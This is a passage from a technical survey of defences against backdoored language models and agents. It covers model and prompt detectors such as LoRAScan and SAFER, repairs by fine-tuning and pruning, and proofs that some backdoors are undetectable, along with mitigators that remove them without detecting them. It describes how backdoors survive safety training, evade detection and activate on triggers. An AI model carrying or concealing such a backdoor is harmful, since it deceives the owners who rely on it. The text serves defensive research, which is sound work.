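Tanveer warns that these counts do not estimate error rates in the wider population of models, because the same models had influenced the rule and some of the backdoored ones were repackaged versions of each other. Even without those problems, zero "backdoored" verdicts among 17 clean models would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 16%.

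The scanner can also flag unusually large changes in the weights if it has a trusted original to compare against, but this check flagged a harmless adapter as well as a backdoored one. Their maximum anomaly scores were 14.1 and 14.6, both far above the threshold of 3. Tanveer also tried a small version of the memory search on two models. The first had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and 31 of its 39 outputs contained the attacker's target phrase, but none contained the trigger. Neither the phrase nor the trigger appeared in the outputs of the second model, whose backdoor was made by editing the weights directly.

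### Rejecting single prompts

A verdict on prompts avoids having to accept or reject the whole model. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, propose a filter for adapters from untrusted sources. It watches the compressed signal Ah, which tends to spike at a few tokens when a prompt contains the trigger. For each place where the adapter attaches to the base model, it computes

s = M log(1 + M/a),

where M is the largest activation over the prompt's tokens and a is the average. If the largest is 10 and the average is 2, s is about 18. If the average is 8, s is only about 8, because the activity is spread over the whole prompt.

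The owner first runs 40 trusted prompts through the model. The filter keeps the 5% of attachment points where s varies least, rescales s at each point by its mean and standard deviation, and averages the results. It rejects any prompt whose average exceeds the median for the trusted prompts by more than three adjusted MADs. Setup takes about 12 seconds, and checking a prompt takes 30 milliseconds.

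Obidov and Guo tested the filter on 75 backdoored adapters for five base models. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and passed 96.6% of 12,475 without one. ONION, an older filter that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, rejected 72.1% and passed 94.4%.

The false positive rate over prompts was 3.4%, although the threshold should flag only about 0.1% of prompts if scores follow a bell curve. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.3% depending on the base model and the backdoor's purpose. Part of the excess probably comes from using the same 40 trusted prompts for every step. Some attachment points will by chance vary little on those prompts, and the filter selects these points, so new prompts look more unusual than they are. The trusted prompts are also general instructions, which may differ from the test prompts.

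This is easier to fix than a bad threshold for models, because clean prompts are plentiful. A conformal test at the 0.1% level needs 999 clean examples. Few owners could find that many comparable clean models, but they could collect 999 ordinary prompts in an afternoon. The prompts have to resemble those that users will actually send.

At the measured rates, if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, only about 3% of rejected prompts will contain one. Obidov and Guo tested no clean adapters, but, as with BehaviorGuard, owners can measure the false positive rate on their own adapter. Suppose that rate is also 3.4% and that rejecting a prompt loses only that prompt's value. With the first section's illustrative detector and a prevalence of 1%, filtering every adapter would then be better than filtering only the flagged ones if the filter prevented a loss of more than about 64 times the adapter's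 entire value. A loss that large is plausible for an adapter that approves payments but unlikely for one that writes product descriptions.

Claims of no false alarms need checking. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines a model's responses instead of its prompts, and reports no false positives among 20 safe responses from one model. But the published counts add up to 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones, although the test had 20 of each. If the three misplaced responses were false alarms, the false positive rate was 15%.

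### Guaranteeing one error and paying in the other

LoRAScan's threshold is meant to limit how many clean prompts it rejects, not how many triggers it misses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, do the reverse. Their method limits the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored:

backdoored inputs accepted / all inputs accepted ≤ α.

It starts from any detection score w and estimates the probability that an input with that score is clean:

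P(clean | w) = (share of clean inputs × density of w among clean inputs) / density of w among all inputs.

The method estimates the density of clean inputs from a clean calibration set and the overall density from the incoming inputs. It needs no examples of the attack, but it must collect a batch of inputs before it can evaluate any of them.

It then accepts inputs in order, starting with the one most likely to be clean, as long as the average probability of a backdoor among the accepted inputs is at most α. Suppose α is 0.1 and six inputs are clean with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. The average probability of a backdoor is 0.07 over the first four and 0.16 over the first five, so the method accepts only the first four.

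Hu and colleagues compared this with SCM, a method that limits the share of clean inputs rejected. They used text classifiers, with the trigger in 20% of test inputs and α = 0.1. The table summarises 24 combinations of model, dataset and attack for each of two detection scores. One score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of clean inputs, and the other detects unusual neuron activity.

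| Method and score | Backdoored share of accepted inputs, average | Combinations within the 10% limit | Clean inputs accepted, average | Clean inputs accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM, distance | 17.7% | 3 of 24 | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| SAFER, distance | 6.8% | 20 of 24 | 85.4% | 55.5% |
| SCM, neuron activity | 14.6% | 6 of 24 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| SAFER, neuron activity | 8.4% | 15 of 24 | 98.3% | 91.6% |

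How many more clean inputs SAFER rejects to get its guarantee depends on the score. With the better score, it rejected only 1.5 percentage points more of the clean inputs than SCM did. With the weaker one, it rejected 9 points more on average, and in the worst case it rejected 44.5% of all clean inputs and still slightly missed its target. Its misses were at most 1.7 points, and the theorem guarantees the target only as the number of inputs grows.

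The 10% limit is also less strict than it sounds. The introduction to the *SAFER* paper describes the controlled error as the share of backdoored inputs that the filter accepts, but the formula measures the share of accepted inputs that are backdoored. If 20% of inputs contain a trigger, a filter that accepts every clean input can also accept 44% of the triggered ones and still meet the limit. If only 1% contain a trigger, the filter can accept every input and meet the limit. To stop 90% of triggered inputs in that case, the owner would have to set α near 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest value that Hu and colleagues tested.

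### Repairs on any language model

An owner who distrusts all these verdicts might prefer to repair every model. Hubinger and colleagues tried to repair their backdoored models with the safety training that developers already use, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, from rewards, or from prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, and training on provocative prompts made them harder to detect, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' account of that work. Safety training seldom includes the trigger, so it has the same problem as retraining the BACKDOORL agents on normal games.

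This result weakens the case for repairing every model. In the first section's terms, the repair leaves r close to L, so it prevents almost no loss. It can also lower the true positive rate of any detector the owner uses afterwards.

Later results are more mixed. Matsuoka notes that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal. This method disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so it does not require the trigger. Obidov and Guo compared seven defences that change the model or how it generates text. Without a defence, 97.4% of triggered prompts produced the attacker's target behaviour. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced this to 9.1%, but the other six defences left it at 91.2% on average.

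Two of those six may not have been tested fairly. Obliviate was designed for a backdoored base model, not a backdoored adapter. CROW retrains a model to keep its internal representations consistent. In every test, its results on triggered prompts were within 0.2 percentage points of those with no defence, so the settings may have been too weak to change anything.

Of the repairs, fine-tuning worked best but did serious damage. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered by models with backdoors designed to stop them refusing. The pruning method, WANDA, deletes weights that contribute little to the model's activity.

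| Base model | With trigger: no repair | With trigger: fine-tuned | With trigger: pruned | No trigger: no repair | No trigger: fine-tuned | No trigger: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 86% | 10% | 87% | 25% | 8% | 48% |
| Llama-3 | 86% | 52% | 91% | 3% | 52% | 51% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 86% | 40% | 85% | 4% | 38% | 19% |
| Vicuna | 88% | 2% | 83% | 12% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama-2 | 87% | 41% | 66% | 3% | 38% | 13% |

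After fine-tuning, the trigger made almost no difference in any of the five models. In DeepSeek and Vicuna, this was because fine-tuning restored refusals. The other three models answered 38% to 52% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, whereas before fine-tuning they had answered 3% or 4% without it. Fine-tuning probably weakened their earlier training to refuse. Pruning was worse because it weakened refusals in all five models and left the backdoor largely intact.

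The damage depended on the backdoor's purpose. When the backdoor made models write negative remarks, fine-tuning reduced that behaviour from 100% of triggered prompts to at most 1.6% and hardly changed ordinary outputs. An owner who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor can't know which of these cases applies.

These figures count only outputs that show the attacker's target behaviour, so they wouldn't change if a repaired model got worse at arithmetic or translation. Yuan and colleagues ran SHINE on clean agents, but this comparison used only backdoored adapters, so it doesn't measure d. If clean Llama-3 adapters reacted to fine-tuning as the backdoored ones did, repairing them would make each one answer about half of all harmful requests.

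## Removing backdoors that cannot be detected: the theoretical case

The detectors described so far make errors that a better detector might avoid. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient detector can find. The owner of such a model can trust it, reject it, or try to remove any backdoor without knowing whether one exists. In 2024, a group that included two of the same researchers proved that this kind of removal can work for tasks with the right mathematical structure.

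### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest supplier trains models by an agreed procedure, and a dishonest one makes backdoored models that imitate them. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Formally, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", the difference

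|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter similar to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power.

The first probability is the detector's true positive rate over models, and the second is its false positive rate. For these models, the two rates are practically equal at every threshold. A detector that flags 5% of clean models also flags 5% of backdoored ones. So if 10 of 1,000 models are backdoored, 1% of the flagged models will be backdoored, the same share as before the test.

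This simplifies the first section's calculation. When t = f, the detector drops out of the inequality, and treating every model beats treating only the flagged ones when

p(L − r) > (1 − p)d.

Treating the flagged models beats doing nothing under the same condition, so the owner should treat either every model or none. If prevalence is 1% and L − r is 100, the limit on d is about 1.01, 19 times the limit of 0.053 with the illustrative detector. But L − r is large only if the treatment works on an undetectable backdoor.

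### Which models the proofs cover

One of the 2022 proofs applies to any classifier, but only against testers who can query the model without looking inside. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the attacker's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This rules out the trigger searches that Neural Cleanse, BIRD and PolicyCleanse rely on. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a method like SHINE could not work out the trigger from past attacks. Someone who examines the model's code might still notice the backdoor.

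Two other proofs hold even if the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. They cover only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and never trained. They also need stronger assumptions about how hard it is to solve certain problems involving lattices, or to find a sparse pattern hidden in noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept, since most networks are trained much more after their random start.

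Two later papers extend the attack. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a similar proof for networks with several fully connected layers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can find, however much computing it uses. The second paper also identifies a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where an outsider without the key can find input changes at least as effective as the backdoor. *ServeGuard* (2026), a defence for released model weights, cites undetectable backdoors as its reason for moving away from detection.

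Unlike these backdoors, those planted through training data are limited by what the model can learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was fully random.

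This result is little help to an owner who has never seen the trigger, because the owner needs examples of inputs that contain it. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that behaves identically but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, an owner would notice that training had no effect, so an attacker who used this method would give up some secrecy.

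### Asking about random inputs instead

The 2022 paper also proposes a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. It averages the model's answers to several noisy copies of an input, much as Xiang and colleagues took a majority vote of such answers to defend against warping triggers. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger too large for the defence to stop.

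Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can also make the model wrong for every input near a chosen one, so that averaging over that neighbourhood returns the attacker's answer. They propose querying the model at random points that may be far from the input. This requires the function to be randomly self-reducible, meaning that the owner can recover its answer for any input from its answers for random inputs. As *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) recounts, computer scientists have long used this property to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability.

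Suppose the true answer is a linear function of a string of bits. This means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. To answer for x, the owner draws a random string r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and adds the two answers. If both are right, the result is

f(x + r) + f(r) = f(x) + f(r) + f(r) = f(x),

because any bit added to itself gives 0. For example, let f be the sum of the first and third of four bits. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. The right answers are 1 for 1101 and 1 for 0110, and they add up to 0, which is the right answer for 1011.

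Now suppose the model is wrong on 10% of all inputs, and the attacker chose which ones. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, so each query has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. At least one of the two answers is wrong at most 20% of the time, and each try is therefore right at least 80% of the time. The owner repeats this with 15 independent strings and takes the majority. If each try fails with a probability of 20%, the chance that eight or more fail is

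Σ C(15, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15,

or about 0.4%.

This works even if x contains a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a pattern in the last 20 bits. If the owner asked about x directly, the model would give the attacker's answer every time. But adding r scrambles those bits, so each query has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the pattern, whether or not x does. A different trigger would not help the attacker, because the model would still be wrong on at most 10% of inputs.

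### What counts as secure removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call such a procedure a mitigator. It can query a suspect model f, may also use correctly labelled examples, and produces a new model g. Let ε₀ be the highest error rate allowed for f, and ε₁ the highest allowed for g. The mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every f with an error rate of at most ε₀. First, the error rate of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability. Second, the probability of obtaining any particular g is almost the same as under a reference process that produces clean models and does not depend on f.

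The attacker's choice of f then has almost no influence on the result. The definition covers every kind of backdoor, including a secret list of people whose applications the model always approves, because f only needs a low average error rate. The owner can check that rate on labelled examples, but must also assume that the true labels have a suitable structure and that the attacker cannot influence them.

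The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model. This is possible for linear functions of bits, for example. Cryptographers widely believe that no algorithm can efficiently learn such a function from random examples with noisy labels, but the function is easy to learn by querying a model that is mostly right.

### The global and local results

A global mitigator produces a clean model, while a local one returns an output for one input at a time. The results in the table all assume that inputs are uniformly random and that the stated type of function fits the true labels about as closely as the suspect model is required to. In the table, n is the number of bits for the bit functions and the number of variables for the others. Raising s makes failure less likely.

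| True labels | Type | Labelled examples | Queries to the suspect model | Suspect model must be | Result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-heavy function of bits | Global | on the order of (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)) | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs | wrong on at most ε₁ of inputs, for a chosen ε₁ above 4ε₀ |
| Linear | Local | none | up to 640s | within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | within δ |
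| Linear, with harmless noise | Local | s | 2s | within δ/n on 90% of inputs | within (1/n + ln s/s^¼)δ |
| Polynomial of degree d | Local | none | s(d + 1) | within δ/[4(80nd²)ᵈ] on all but 1/20d of inputs | within δ |

The global result uses the fact that any function of bits, each written as +1 or −1, is a weighted sum of products of those bits. For example, the majority of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value, so the majority function above is ½-heavy. Small decision trees are also τ-heavy, with a τ that depends on their depth.

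The mitigator first queries the suspect model to find the products with large weights. Like a detector, this step needs a threshold, but the assumptions ensure that no weight lies near it. Every product in the true function has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other product has a weight of at most τ/3, so a cut-off of τ/2 separates them perfectly. The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. It keeps only the list of products from the suspect model, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

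The accuracy requirement is strict. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 bits, τ is 1/32, so the suspect model may be wrong on only about 7 inputs in a million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the owner would need to test the model on about 440,000 labelled examples and find no errors. Even for τ = 1, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no function, the error limit is 0.7%. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. That detector's 10% error rate would exceed the limit whatever structure tax fraud had.

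The local results are for numerical predictions. The mitigator draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x, each uniformly random on its own. Adding a random r to x would not work here because the result might not be a valid input. The mitigator queries the model at both points, extends a straight line through the two answers to estimate the value at x, and takes the median of these estimates over many repetitions. With s = 10, this takes up to 6,400 queries and fails with a probability of at most 0.02%, however many variables there are.

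Extending the line magnifies the model's errors. With 100 variables, an answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on 99% of inputs. For a polynomial of degree 2, which needs three points on each line, the model would have to be about 4 billion times as precise as the answer.

The version for harmless noise reduces this magnification and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer. However, its proven upper limit on the probability of failure is 4 exp(−(ln s)²/1152), which stays above 100% until s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷. This limit shows how the method improves with more data, but it gives an owner no usable guarantee.

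### What happens to an honest model

The guarantee applies to any sufficiently accurate model, so the procedure produces practically the same result from an honest model as from a backdoored one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes any germs and is harmless if there are none. However, the theorems only limit the harm to an honest model and do not rule it out.

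In the example with bits, the procedure would improve an honest model that is wrong on a random 10% of inputs, reducing its error rate to about 0.4%. But suppose the true labels follow a linear function on only 95% of inputs, and an honest model has also learned the other 5%. The procedure would replace its correct answers on that 5% with the linear function's wrong ones, raising its error rate from zero to about 5%. If 1% of models had undetectable backdoors, applying the procedure to every model would then be worthwhile only if an untreated backdoor did more harm per answer, averaged over all answers, than about five ordinary mistakes.

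Still, this is a stronger kind of guarantee than those for the earlier treatments. If the assumptions about the task hold, a single proof shows that the method removes any backdoor and limits the harm to honest models. SHINE's bound on lost performance does not show that the backdoor is gone, and the projection theorem covers only triggers outside the safe subspace.

### From functions to agents

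Removing a backdoor without detecting it requires the true labels to have some structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that without it, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting random labelled examples, because the model's answers for other inputs reveal nothing about the correct label for x. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a different setting, in which the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They find that defence can be easier than learning, but is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to conceal how a program works. Large neural networks are probably that rich, since they can represent any logical circuit of comparable size.

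An agent's policy is also a function, so an owner could in principle apply a local mitigator to each decision. This would not disturb the environment, because the owner can query the network for an action without carrying it out. The local guarantees hold for every valid input, including situations that an attacker steers the agent into. Errors add up over a long game, but more queries can compensate. In the example with bits, 15 tries per step would give an average of eight or nine wrong answers in 2,000 steps, while 45 tries would reduce the chance of even one to below 1%.

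Memory is a more serious problem, because the proofs treat the model as a fixed function that answers each query separately. An agent that remembers its previous query could add r to x + r and recover x, including any trigger. The agents in BACKDOORL have this kind of memory. The owner could reset it before each query, but the agent would then lose information it needs to play.

The owner could instead treat the agent's whole history as the input and query the agent on random histories. In a competitive game, the input would have to go back far enough to contain the whole series of trigger moves. The correct action would then have to be a self-reducible function of entire histories, which nobody has shown for any realistic game.

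Even for a single observation, the required structure is probably missing. Adding random bits to a Breakout screen produces static, and an agent's good results on real screens are not evidence of how it will respond to static. We also know of no way to work out the right move on one screen from the right moves on random ones. A screen often has more than one good move, so two good agents can disagree. The owner can check their moves against rewards but has no correct labels.

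Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether broader, more realistic families of tasks have suitable structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents a tool that automates the search for self-reductions, which experts had done by hand for four decades. But the tool runs a program on random values, so it needs a program that already computes the function. Someone buying an agent to drive a car would not have such a program.
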